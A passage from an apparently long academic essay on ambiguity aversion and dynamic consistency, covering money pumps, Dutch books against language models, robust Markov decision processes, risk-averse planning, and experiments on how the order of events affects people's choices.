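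McClennen's agent makes the same choice as Machina's, but for a different reason. Machina's agent still prefers black after the news because it takes into account the risk it has already borne. McClennen's agent might prefer red if it considered the choice in isolation, but it chooses black because that was its plan.

The difficulty is that when the resolute agent comes to choose, the benefits of having planned are already in the past. It can take red, it thinks red is better, and nobody will punish it. If it takes black because it now prefers black all things considered, its preferences haven't changed and there was nothing to be resolute about. If it still prefers red, it is acting against its own preference. Johan Gustafsson, whose *Money-Pump Arguments* defends expected utility by showing how other agents lose money, thinks resoluteness stops looking like an escape once somebody spells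 out how it works. The objection has some force, but an agent that does stick to its plan still keeps the 2/3.

### Should the agent be embarrassed?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, published the next year as *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that an ambiguity-averse agent has no defensible response when it no longer wants to follow its plan. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, by which a choice is rational if the agent doesn't regret it after somebody explains it without adding new information. People who judge an event to be less likely than a special case of it usually fail this test, because they see their mistake once somebody points it out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who make Ellsberg's choices would also be embarrassed if they saw where those choices lead over time.

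The naive agent pays for a bet it already had. The sophisticated agent refuses free information, which has been compared to a statistician choosing not to look at all the data. One objection to the agent that keeps its plan is an example about sunk costs. At the start, the agent can pay S to add yellow to its winning colours. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent then chooses between red and black, whether or not it paid.

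With S = 0.3, paying and then choosing black is worth 2/3 − 0.3 = 0.37, while not paying and choosing red is worth 1/3. So the agent pays, and if the ball isn't yellow it sticks with black. With S = 0.4 it doesn't pay, and it chooses red. In both cases it has the same information about the urn and faces the same two bets, apart from money it can't get back, which economics students are taught to ignore.

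"Sunk cost" is a slightly unfair name for this. The agent would also take the yellow prize and choose black if S were zero, so it is responding to the prize it would have won on yellow, not to the spending. Any agent that rejects consequentialism takes such prizes into account, and someone who finds that reasonable has little new reason to be embarrassed by this choice.

Siniscalchi makes a similar point in a published reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*. The three are consequentialism, dynamic consistency and complete freedom in one's attitude to ambiguity. Siniscalchi concedes that the naive agent is irrational, because it can end up with something worse in every state, but he isn't entirely comfortable with dropping consequentialism either. Under one updating rule by Hanany and Klibanoff, an agent that has paid S = 0.3 discards every distribution in which black has a probability below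 1/6, which is just enough to keep it from preferring red to black. An agent that hasn't paid keeps all the distributions, even though it has the same evidence about the urn.

Siniscalchi defends the sophisticated agent's refusal to hear whether the ball is yellow. The refusal affects more than what the agent knows, because the agent will choose according to its later preferences if it hears the news and its present ones if it doesn't. An agent that could bind itself to any plan would never pay to avoid information, because it could commit to ignoring what it learned.

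In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, the information has no use even for an agent that can commit to a plan, so Siniscalchi changes the example. Without the information, the agent must now choose between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on black alone. If it first learns whether the ball is yellow, it can choose differently in each case, so it could win on both black and yellow. For an agent that can commit, this raises the best attainable value from 1/3 to 2/3. An agent that can't commit will bet on red after hearing "not yellow" and end up with 1/3, the same as without the information, so it is indifferent to receiving it. Siniscalchi also has a four-state example in which an agent that can't commit still gains from information.

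Al-Najjar and Weinstein also disagree with Siniscalchi about whether an agent has good reason to want to bind itself. They accept that a smoker may flush away cigarettes, because the smoker can't reason the craving away. But they argue that an agent's way of handling uncertainty is a mental construct, which it can replace if it doesn't like the results. Siniscalchi answers that we should study only preferences the agent has already reconsidered and kept, and that calling such preferences embarrassing just expresses a taste for dynamic consistency.

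Siniscalchi seems right that an agent can refuse the news without disliking information. But the reply makes rationality depend heavily on what the agent feels after reflection, which is hard to apply to the maxmin program. The program doesn't reflect on its choices, and whoever wrote it can replace the rule. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, grant that the ambiguity literature exposed real gaps in Bayesian theory, which doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. They regard the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiments as the misapplication of a habit that serves people well when an opponent can manipulate the odds.

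### What the exploitation argument needs

Al-Najjar and Weinstein conceded that sophistication at least keeps the agent from choosing something worse in every state. Elga and Gustafsson argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (2026) that it doesn't. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to give up, for no gain, something it could have kept for free.

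Their argument applies to the coin and the bag of marbles. Suppose an agent prefers a bet on heads to a bet on blue, and a bet on tails to a bet on yellow. Someone will toss the coin, draw a marble and announce only whether they match, where heads matches blue and tails matches yellow.

If they match, heads and blue win or lose together, as do tails and yellow, so the agent no longer prefers heads to blue or tails to yellow. If they don't match, blue wins exactly when tails does, and yellow wins exactly when heads does. The agent then prefers heads to blue only if it prefers heads to tails, and tails to yellow only if it prefers tails to heads. It can't have both preferences, so it knows in advance that it will lose at least one of the original two, whichever announcement it hears.

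Suppose an agent prefers a bet on heads to a bet on blue by more than two cents, but will lose that preference after an announcement, whatever is announced. It holds the bet on heads, with a one-cent charge attached. It can pay a second cent to leave at once with its bet, or it can wait for the announcement and then either keep the bet or exchange it for a bet on blue with no charge. If it waits, it will make the exchange, because blue will then be at least as good as heads and comes without the charge. A sophisticated agent foresees the exchange and pays the second cent to avoid it, although it could have kept the bet without paying that cent by turning down every offer.

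The naive agent loses in a similar tree, and so does a myopic one, which treats each offer as if it were the last. Both would start with a slightly improved bet on blue, exchange it for a bet on heads, and then, after the announcement, exchange that for a plain bet on blue.

The argument needs no sets of probabilities and no particular updating rule, but it does need the following:

- The agent can rank any two bets, its rankings are transitive both before and after the news, and its tastes for the prizes stay the same.
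- It is consequentialist after the news.
- It will pay at least a tiny amount for the bet it prefers. An agent that uses ambiguity only to break ties is therefore exempt.
- It knows which offers are coming and what it will want, and at each point it acts on the preferences it has then.

A resolute agent escapes because it doesn't meet the last condition, and Machina's agent escapes because it doesn't meet the second. The argument also seems to assume that the agent values a tree by the bet it will end up holding, however the news arrives. An agent like Segal's, which treats uncertainty in two stages differently from uncertainty in one, could reject that assumption. The argument doesn't assume that the agent will choose sensibly even at points it could reach only by mistake, which critics of backward induction often dispute. Teddy Seidenfeld's earlier argument, from 1988, relied on a stronger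 form of backward induction.

Defenders of the sophisticated agent can still dispute the words "could have kept". The agent knows that it would exchange heads for blue after the announcement, so it wouldn't follow the plan "turn down every offer", and Strotz's planner doesn't count such plans as options. Elga and Gustafsson do count it as an option, because only the agent's own later preferences would stop it from following the plan. Siniscalchi agrees that rational preferences must not lead to strictly dominated choices, so much of the disagreement is about whether an agent has an option that it knows it won't take.

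EJT, a philosopher writing about AI safety, points out that money-pump arguments are usually used to show what rationality requires, while people in AI safety use them to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms. This prediction also requires that either someone makes money-pump offers in practice or the agent or its developers foresee them, and that the losses are worth the trouble of fixing.

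### Money pumps against language models

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper tried this kind of exploitation on language models in *Dutch books and money pumps* (2025). According to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), they found that traders can exploit models' incoherent probabilities with Dutch books and their intransitive preferences with money pumps. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses the agent money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5, and trades at those prices. A trader can sell it one bet that pays €1 if it rains and another that pays €1 if it doesn't. The model pays €1.10 for the two bets and gets back €1 either way, so it loses €0.10.

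The Dutch book and the money pump both exploit a static incoherence. In the Dutch book, the two probabilities are already inconsistent when the model outputs them. A money pump built on intransitive preferences takes several trades, but the agent's preferences don't have to change between them. If the agent always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can move it from C to B to A and back to C, charging a fee for each trade. The trader who exploits the naive maxmin program depends on news that reverses the program's preferences, and can't simply repeat the trades.

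Later work has mostly refined the static tests. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for probabilities of events built from stock returns, then used linear programming to find the largest profit a trader could guarantee. With total stakes limited to €1, the profit in the rain example would be €0.05. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence. It grew when the events had richer logical relations, and irrelevant prompt details could increase it tenfold. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books across different descriptions of the same event, nested events, and an event and its opposite.

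Traders may have less to gain from an agent's intransitive preferences. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that their choices were generally transitive. The violations occurred only in versions tuned for chat or for following instructions. These models are old, and the result doesn't show whether a current model's preferences would stay the same after it received new information.

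The maxmin program would pass both kinds of static test. It gives every bet a number, so its preferences are transitive both before and after the news. A trader also can't build a Dutch book from the bets it accepts before the news. It would pay nothing for a bet on black and wouldn't sell one for less than 2/3. Every bet it accepts has an expected value of at least zero under all the distributions in its range, so the bets together can't be a sure loss. Passing these tests doesn't show that the program is safe to leave alone with money, because one announcement between two offers is enough to make it pay for the bet it started with.

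## Can a machine agent be built to avoid the conflict?

The maxmin program's designer can rewrite it to avoid the conflict. The simplest change is to make it resolute, so that it carries out its plan even if it later prefers a different action. But many planning programs recompute the best action at every step, so their later preferences must agree with the plan. There are several ways to ensure this, and each involves a tradeoff.

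### Filling in the missing combinations

Each distribution in the program's range for the three-colour urn fixes the probability that the ball isn't yellow and the probability that it is black if it isn't yellow. If b is the probability of black, these are 1/3 + b and b/(1/3 + b). The first ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the second from 0 to 2/3. They rise together, which is why yellow was a hedge for black.

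Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, call a set of distributions rectangular if it contains every combination of its first-stage probabilities with its conditional probabilities. The program's range doesn't. For example, it has no distribution in which the ball is certainly neither yellow nor black. To make the range rectangular, we add all the missing combinations. Let m be the probability of "not yellow" and q the probability of black given "not yellow", and let each take any value in its range:

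black or yellow: min over m and q of (1 − m) + mq = 0, at m = 1 and q = 0

red or yellow: min over m and q of (1 − m) + m(1 − q) = 1/3, at m = 1 and q = 2/3

| Bet | Original range | Filled-in range | After "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The program now prefers "red or yellow" from the start, and still prefers it after hearing that the ball isn't yellow. The trader who sold it "black or yellow" and then bought it back no longer has a trade to offer. But the program has become consistent by losing its preference for "black or yellow", which caused the trouble. Epstein and Schneider work through a milder case, in which b lies between 1/6 and 1/2. In that case the value of "black or yellow" falls only from 2/3 to 4/9, but "red or yellow" is worth 1/2, so the preference still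 disappears.

The same thing happens with the coin and the bag of marbles. The filled-in range lets the share of blue be 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails, so the program values the mixed bet at 0.4 before the toss. It therefore plans to swap the bet for a 45% chance of the prize. It follows that plan, but in doing so it gives up an even chance of winning.

Epstein and Schneider prove that a maxmin agent that ignores what can no longer happen is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. This is consistent with the argument that the two requirements together imply expected utility, because that argument requires them to hold for every event the agent might learn, and a rectangular agent satisfies them only for a fixed sequence of announcements. If the announcement is whether the ball is red rather than whether it is yellow, the original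 range is already rectangular, because every distribution in it gives red a probability of 1/3, but the filled-in range is not. So the designer has to know what the agent will learn and when, and a trader who can choose what to announce may be able to get around the precaution.

Oddly, the filled-in range also makes the program value a bet on red at 1/9, although it knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider's general answer is that the set an agent uses to choose need not be the set of possibilities it believes in, since the first also reflects the agent's backward reasoning. That makes the value less odd, but the program would still refuse to pay 0.2 for a bet it knows has a one-in-three chance of winning. Epstein and Schneider themselves consider dynamic consistency problematic in the urn case but natural when each step has its own ambiguity, as when a quantity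 moves up or down each period and the agent knows only a range for the chance of a rise. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) gives a similar condition for agents that follow the smooth model.

### Planning with uncertain transition probabilities

Engineers need the same condition for a practical reason. They often model a machine's task as a Markov decision process. In each state, the machine picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state, and collects a reward. If the machine has these probabilities, it can compute the best policy, or rule for picking actions, by backward induction.

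Usually somebody has to estimate these probabilities from data, and as Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out, the best policy may be very sensitive to errors in them. A robust Markov decision process replaces each probability distribution with a set, and the machine looks for the policy with the best worst case. In other words, it is a maxmin agent. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, gives the equation for backward induction in this setting. Write P(s, a) for the set of distributions over the next state when the machine takes action a in state s. The value of being in state s at time n is

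V(s, n) = max over a of [min over p in P(s, a) of the expected value of (reward + V(next state, n + 1))]

The equation takes the worst case separately for each state and action. Iyengar justifies this by imagining an opponent who picks the probabilities after seeing the policy. If the sets are rectangular, the opponent's choice in one state doesn't limit its later choices. The worst case for the whole process then consists of the worst cases for the separate steps, so the machine can find them one at a time.

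Without rectangularity, solving the equation can produce a policy that is worse than an alternative whatever the true probabilities are. In the example with the coin and the bag, the resulting policy gives up an even chance of winning for a 45% chance, because the equation uses one share of blue after heads and a different share after tails, although there is only one bag.

Iyengar makes the same point with Ellsberg's urn. A rectangular model behaves as if an independent copy of the urn settled the choice between red and black, which Iyengar calls "a very counterintuitive prior indeed". Still, Iyengar thinks rectangularity often suits problems with a fixed end, because the ambiguity in different periods typically has independent sources. Over longer periods, its suitability depends on how fast the world changes. A vehicle may return to a junction after the traffic delays have changed, but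 a data network works much faster, so the unknown delay may still be the same.

When the assumption fits, a robust policy can give up little reward. Iyengar tested robust policies on randomly generated problems in which the machine decides when to stop a process. In one set with 100 states and ten periods, a policy designed for 95% confidence in the estimates earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy if the estimates were right, but its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as high.

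*Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a shorter version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work, distinguishes an opponent that picks the probabilities once from one that can change them every period. The first is closer to how statisticians estimate probabilities, but planning against it seems hard. Backward induction solves the problem with the second opponent, and the solution gives a cautious bound for the first. With rewards discounted over time, the gap between the two closes as the horizon grows. But this result also treats each state's probabilities separately, so we can conclude little from it about links between states like those in the coin example.

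### When the uncertainties are linked

Such links are common. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives the example of a joint confidence region for all the transition probabilities, in which a large error in one estimate leaves less room for errors in the others. In medicine, the same genetic or demographic factors can affect how a patient moves between many states of health.

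The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give an example of how much can depend on a link between unknown probabilities. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability p, and the other leads there with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, the machine reaches a bad state. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Suppose the machine has only the information that p is either 0 or 1, so one action always leads to the good state and the other never does.

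- If the opponent can pick p separately for each action, both actions lead to the bad state, and every policy is worth 0.
- If one p applies to both actions but can change on every visit, tossing a coin between them gives an even chance of the good state. This is Raiffa's coin again.
- If p never changes, the machine can try one action and switch if it fails. It then reaches the good state on every visit except possibly the first.

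The third policy needs memory because the machine starts in the same state each time and has to recall what happened before. Wang and Si generalise this idea to machines judged by their long-run average reward. They measure a learning method by its regret, the gap between what it earns and what the best policy would have earned on average had the machine known the probabilities. A method whose expected regret grows more slowly than time for every distribution in the set also has the best worst case, even if the set is not rectangular. Such a method exists if, roughly, no early mistake is permanent.

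A machine can perform poorly while it learns, since it has to keep experimenting. Wang and Si propose that it follow the best policy for the worst-case probabilities while running a statistical test on them, and start learning only when the test rejects those probabilities. The accumulated shortfall from the long-run average then stays bounded. This works well for a machine that runs for years in an environment that doesn't change, but it doesn't help an agent facing one draw from an urn.

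Other recent work examines how hard policies are to compute. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2013 theorem by Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues that, without rectangularity, even working out the worst case for a given policy is NP-hard. This means no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the problems get larger. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the theorem doesn't apply when the set consists of all probabilities within a certain distance of a central estimate, using a standard family of distances. According to *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), finding the best policy can be NP-hard even when evaluating one is easy, and methods that improve a policy in small steps can get stuck before reaching the best one. *Revisiting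 Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that even with rectangular transition probabilities, the problem is NP-hard if the costs in different states are linked.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

A machine that knows every probability can have the same difficulty if it is cautious about risk. A common measure of risk is conditional value at risk, the average reward in the worst fraction α of cases. Banking regulators use it, as do researchers who train machines for tasks such as driving.

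Suppose α is ½, so the machine ranks its options by the average of the worst half of outcomes. A coin toss starts the episode. Heads pays 100 and ends it. After tails, the machine chooses between 40 for certain and an even chance of 90 or nothing.

| | Take the 40 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Worst half, before the toss | 40 | 45 |
| Worst half, after tails | 40 | 0 |

Before the toss, the worst half of outcomes is everything that can happen after tails, so the machine averages over the whole gamble and plans to take it. After tails, the worst half of the remaining outcomes pays nothing, so the machine takes the 40 instead.

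The machine's problem is structurally similar to the urn problem, because the average of the worst half is also the lowest expected reward over all distributions that at most double the probability of any outcome. The machine therefore acts as a maxmin agent even though it knows the true probabilities, and its set of distributions is generally not rectangular. It would be consistent if it applied the measure afresh at each step and worked backwards, but it would then plan to take the 40, which does not maximise the worst-half average for the whole episode.

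Another remedy keeps the original objective. For a total reward X, conditional value at risk equals

max over z of [z − (1/α) × expected shortfall of X below z]

Here z acts as a target. Once the target is fixed, the machine only has to minimise its average shortfall, which is an ordinary expected value, so backward induction works. The machine must also track the reward it has collected so far, because earning 30 earlier reduces any later shortfall by 30. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott therefore added the accumulated reward to the state in 2011. In the example, a target of 90 is best. After tails, the gamble falls short of it by 45 on average and the safe option by 50, so the machine gambles as planned.

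The target also depends on outcomes that can no longer happen. If heads had paid 30 instead of 100, the best target would be 30, and after tails the machine would take the 40. Its two options after tails are the same in both cases, and only the payment after heads differs. So a machine that uses this remedy violates consequentialism, although it needs only two extra numbers to apply it.

The accumulated reward can take any value in a continuous range, which makes the calculation slow. Many researchers have instead tracked a risk level between 0 and 1. This method divides the worst cases among the possible next states, so the machine has to be more cautious in some states than in others. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method gives the right value for a fixed policy but can fail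 when the machine uses it to choose a policy.

Their counterexample has two equally likely states, and α is again ½. One state pays 10. In the other, the machine chooses between 0 for certain and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. The worst half of outcomes averages 0 if the machine takes the safe option and −14 if it gambles, so the best possible value is 0. The method gives 4, which no policy can achieve, and using finer risk levels doesn't fix the error. In effect, the method lets the machine choose its action after an imaginary opponent has decided how to divide the worst cases, but the machine has to commit first.

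Researchers had claimed that several published algorithms were optimal on the basis of this method, and others had applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues confirm that adding the accumulated reward to the state remains correct. They also show that tracking risk levels works for value at risk, which is a single cut-off in the distribution of rewards rather than an average below it. For value at risk, dividing up the worst cases is itself a maximisation, so doing it before or after choosing the policy gives the same result.

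### Remembering the branches not taken

For an ambiguity-averse agent, too, the alternative to filling in the range is to let its choices depend on branches that didn't happen. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) characterizes the two usual updating rules by what the branch that didn't happen would have to pay for the agent's updated valuations to match its earlier ones. Under prior-by-prior updating, they match if that branch would have paid what the agent's bet is now worth to it. Under maximum likelihood updating, for a class of maxmin agents that includes the urn program, they match if that branch would have paid the best possible prize. That is why maximum likelihood updating kept the plan to bet on "black or yellow" but reversed the preference for red over black, where yellow pays nothing.

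An agent could instead remember what the other branch would actually have paid. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020 for research on AI alignment, builds this into the update. The agent deletes from each distribution the states that it now knows are false. It doesn't discard their value, but adds it to that distribution as a constant. For the urn, it is enough to look at the two ends of the range. Suppose yellow would have paid the prize:

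| Distribution | Red | Black | Constant from yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| No yellow balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

After "not yellow", a bet on black is worth 2/3 in both rows, while a bet on red is worth 1 in the first and 1/3 in the second. The worst case is 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent keeps black, as planned. If yellow would have paid nothing, the constants are 0 and the worst case is 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent keeps red. The full update also rescales these values, which doesn't change their order. Machina's agent leaves the untaken branches in its calculation. This agent makes the same choices with a more compact memory.

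However, the agent's choice depends on what goes into the constant. Suppose the coin lands heads and the program with the marbles has stored its plan to keep its bet after tails. Keeping the bet now is worth 0.5 overall and swapping is worth 0.425, so it keeps. If it instead assumes that it would have swapped after tails, keeping is worth 0.425 and swapping 0.45, so it swaps. Each assumption leads to the behaviour it assumes, but only the first gives the even chance in the original plan. A fresh copy of the program must therefore be given the plan for tails as well as the prizes. The constants also depend on how much the agent values those prizes, so two agents with the same evidence about the urn but different goals can have different "beliefs".

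Under Hanany and Klibanoff's 2007 rules, an agent keeps an ordinary set of probabilities but chooses which ones to update. According to Kovach, a dynamically consistent agent of this kind has to take account of its past choices and the options it had. One of these rules came up in the sunk-cost example, where the agent that discards just enough distributions to stick with black values red and black equally. The rule therefore makes its plan acceptable but not strictly better than the alternative.

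The robust control models that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed for economics have a similar feature. In these models, an agent guards against errors in its model of the economy. Epstein and Schneider show that such an agent carries out the plan it chose, although its ranking of other plans may change. They describe two savers who have the same wealth and face the same prices from now on, but would have faced different prices if some event had turned out otherwise. The two can make different choices. Epstein and Schneider consider this a weakness of the model, but the difference allows each saver to keep the plan that looked best at the start.

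How much a machine has to remember depends on its preferences. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how to find the smallest sufficient memory for an agent whose tastes or caution depend on what has happened to it. The agent can treat two histories as the same if they end in the same physical state, give every later plan the same value, and remain interchangeable after any further step. For example, an agent that cares about its accumulated reward can forget the order in which it earned that reward. These histories contain only what happened, so an agent that keeps its plan by remembering untaken branches also has to store something about those branches.

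### Letting the arrival of news matter

The remaining approach keeps both dynamic consistency and consequentialism but relaxes reduction over time, so two bets that pay the same in every state can differ in value if information about them arrives differently. Jian Li in 2020, and Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in 2021, proposed models along these lines.

In a simple version, if there will be no announcement, the maxmin program uses its original range and so keeps its preference for "black or yellow". If someone will announce whether the ball is yellow, the program works backwards. After "not yellow", black is worth 0, and the probability of that announcement may be as high as 1, so "black or yellow" is worth 0 in advance. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3 by the same calculation, so the program chooses it and sticks to it. These are the values from the filled-in range, but the program now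 uses that range only when an announcement is due.

The drawback is that this program dislikes the news in more cases than the sophisticated agent does, including when it holds "black or yellow" and has no further choice to make. The announcement can't affect whether the program wins, but it lowers the value of its bet from 2/3 to 0, so a trader could charge it up to two thirds of the prize for keeping quiet.

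## How do people behave when the order of events is changed?

A program that would pay a trader not to tell it a result has a preference about when its uncertainty resolves, even if it can do nothing about the result. Economists have tested whether people have such preferences too. In most of these experiments, they moved a coin toss or a die roll from after a draw to before it, kept the payments the same, and compared people's choices under the two orders.

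### Moving the toss

Oechssler and colleagues ran their marble experiment in Heidelberg with a separate group of students for each of three timings. Each student named one colour for heads and one for tails. This was the only paid decision each student made, so no other bet could act as a hedge.

| Group | Order of events | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Draw first | Choose, draw the marble, toss the coin | 60 |
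| Coin first | Choose, toss the coin and show it, draw the marble | 58 |
| Coin under a cup | Toss the coin unseen, choose, show the coin, draw the marble | 60 |

If people value each branch separately, fewer of them should choose a mixed bet when the coin comes first. The experimenters expected even fewer to do so when the coin was under the cup, because one of the two colours a subject named was already irrelevant.

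In the draw-first group, 33% of subjects hedged. The share in the coin-first group was almost the same (p = 0.80, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large four times in five). Slightly fewer people hedged when the coin was under the cup, but none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The published version, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom* (Oechssler, Rau and Roomets, 2019), concludes that the axiom "seems to hold".

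With groups of this size, though, the experiment could have missed quite a large effect. A p-value of 0.80 corresponds to a difference of about 2 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is

√(0.33 × 0.67 × (1/60 + 1/58)) ≈ 0.087

The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 17 percentage points to either side of the estimate. The result would be unsurprising even if tossing the coin first had cut the true share of hedgers nearly in half. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 33% to about 12%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller fall.

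A more basic difficulty is that few people hedged in the first place. Only 33% did, significantly less than the 50% expected if people chose at random. People who don't notice that the mixed bet removes the ambiguity have no reason to choose differently when the toss moves. Each subject also answered only one question, so the design doesn't show which of them disliked ambiguity. Somebody who is neutral towards ambiguity and thinks blue and yellow equally likely should be indifferent between all four bets, whatever the order.

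Other experiments did measure attitudes to ambiguity, and they found little sign that people who dislike it choose to randomise. Baillon and colleagues report that in a 2011 experiment by Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler, only 6 of 35 ambiguity-averse subjects liked randomisation. They also describe a further experiment in the published marble paper, in which about half the subjects hedged, whether or not they were ambiguity averse, as would happen if they had ticked answers at random.

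Oechssler and Roomets (2019), in *Savage vs. Anscombe-Aumann*, made the hedge more attractive by paying more for it. They offered 124 students in Arizona six bets on a coin and a bag of marbles, and always drew the marble before tossing the coin. In the main version, a bet on heads or tails paid $20, a bet on one colour paid $21 and a mixed bet paid $22. In this order, the mixed bet has the same even chance of winning as the coin bet and pays more. Anscombe and Aumann's framework therefore rules out the coin bet for any agent that prefers more money, whatever its attitude to ambiguity.

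Even so, 43 subjects chose a coin bet, 42 a mixed bet and 39 a colour. The choices weren't random, although these totals alone are consistent with picking at random from the six bets, two of each type. When Oechssler and Roomets swapped the $21 and $22 prizes for a second group, the share betting on a colour rose from 26% to 48%. Subjects who gave ambiguity-averse answers to a hypothetical three-colour question were also about 20 percentage points more likely to choose a coin bet. Many people who wanted a known chance of winning seem not to have recognised that the mixed bet offered one. Fewer than 5% discussed the combined outcomes of the coin and the marble when they explained their choices in writing.

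Similar behaviour under the two timings in the marble experiment is weak evidence that people reason as Raiffa did. An agent that values the mixed bet at 0.5 in both orders satisfies reversal of order, but so does an agent that values it at 0.25 in both. The second agent treats the bet as ambiguous even when the draw comes first, so it gets no hedge in either order. In Calford's 2026 experiment, choices fitted neither Raiffa's view nor its main rivals, which suggests that no single account describes most people.

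### When a die decides which answer counts

The random incentive system gives people a hedge even if they don't look for one. To observe Ellsberg's pattern, an experimenter has to ask about both colours. Paying for only one of the two answers, chosen at random, is meant to make people treat each question as if it were the only one. Baillon and colleagues measured how much ambiguity aversion this method hides.

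The experimenters used the known and unknown bags of two chips from their proof, with a prize of €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one. In the control group, subjects picked a colour and then a bag, and were paid for that choice. One choice is enough to identify ambiguity aversion. An agent with a single probability for each colour should pick the more likely colour and take the unknown bag for its larger prize, so anyone who picks the known bag is strictly ambiguity averse.

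The other subjects chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and a die determined which of the two choices counted. In one group, a volunteer rolled the die after drawing the chips. In another, the volunteer rolled it before anyone had chosen, and subjects chose with the result beside them in a sealed envelope. The envelope was meant to make it obvious that the roll had already determined which choice would count.

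For a subject who dislikes ambiguity enough to give up the extra 20 cents, the theories make these predictions:

| How the subject thinks | One choice | Die first | Die last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each question separately | Known bag | Known bag for both | Known bag for both |
| Combines the questions and satisfies statewise monotonicity | Known bag | Known bag for both | Something else |
| Combines the questions and satisfies reversal of order | Known bag | Something else | Something else |

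The last column follows from Raiffa's argument, because choosing the unknown bag for both colours is then a complete hedge with the larger prize. When the die comes first, a subject who satisfies statewise monotonicity no longer takes this hedge into account, but one who satisfies reversal of order still does.

In the control group, 50% of 84 subjects chose the known bag. With the die first, 28.7% of 87 subjects chose it for both colours, and with the die last, 25.3% of another 87 did. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated the questions separately and the other half combined them. Because rolling the die first rather than last made almost no difference, they think the subjects who combined the questions satisfied reversal of order. This surprised them, because they had expected the envelope to restore more of the missing ambiguity aversion.

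Random choice alone does not seem to explain the fall, although the percentages are almost exactly what it would produce. Somebody who picks bags at random takes the known bag half the time when asked once, and takes it both times a quarter of the time when asked twice. But for noise alone to produce such a large fall, roughly nine in ten subjects would have had to choose at random. In that case, no more than about 55% would have chosen the same bag for both colours, even if all the other subjects did so. The actual shares were 71% with the die first and 66% with the die last.

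The conclusion about order is less certain than the conclusion about hidden ambiguity aversion. The difference between the two timings estimates the share of subjects who combined the questions and satisfied statewise monotonicity. That difference was 3.4 points, give or take about 13, so the true figure could be as high as 17 of the roughly 25 points by which ambiguity aversion fell. Two further groups, totalling 176 subjects, answered six questions instead of two, and their shares under the two timings were practically identical. Adding these groups lowers the upper limit to about 11 points. Some of the people who combined the questions may well have satisfied statewise monotonicity, but they were probably a minority.

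The extra questions, which also varied the prizes, showed that most subjects who didn't choose the known bag both times were neutral or only weakly averse to ambiguity, and few were ambiguity seeking. So the die mostly makes people who dislike ambiguity look neutral, as the theory predicts. It is harder to say whether they hedge on purpose. About a third of the subjects who answered two questions chose a different bag for each colour, which is not a full hedge, and Baillon and colleagues accept that some may have followed a rule of thumb.

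These findings seem to conflict with the abstract of the marble experiment, which says that hedging is not necessarily a common problem for experimenters. But the two experiments count different behaviour as hedging. In the marble experiment, people had to name different colours for heads and tails, whereas here they hedged by choosing the bag with the larger prize twice, which somebody could do without having thought about hedging. An experimenter who pays for one random answer would still underestimate how many people dislike ambiguity, and rolling the die earlier would not solve the problem.

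### Filling the bag later

In the models of Saito and of Ke and Zhang, when someone fills the bag matters more than when someone draws from it. Baillon and colleagues had filled the unknown bag before any subjects arrived, so they ran a follow-up in which they filled it in the laboratory.

Two groups made a single choice, and the experimenter filled the bag before or after they chose. In two other groups, subjects first drew an envelope that determined which of their two answers would count. The experimenter then filled the bag, again before or after the subjects chose. Everyone sealed their choices in an envelope so that they wouldn't suspect the experimenter of filling the bag against them.

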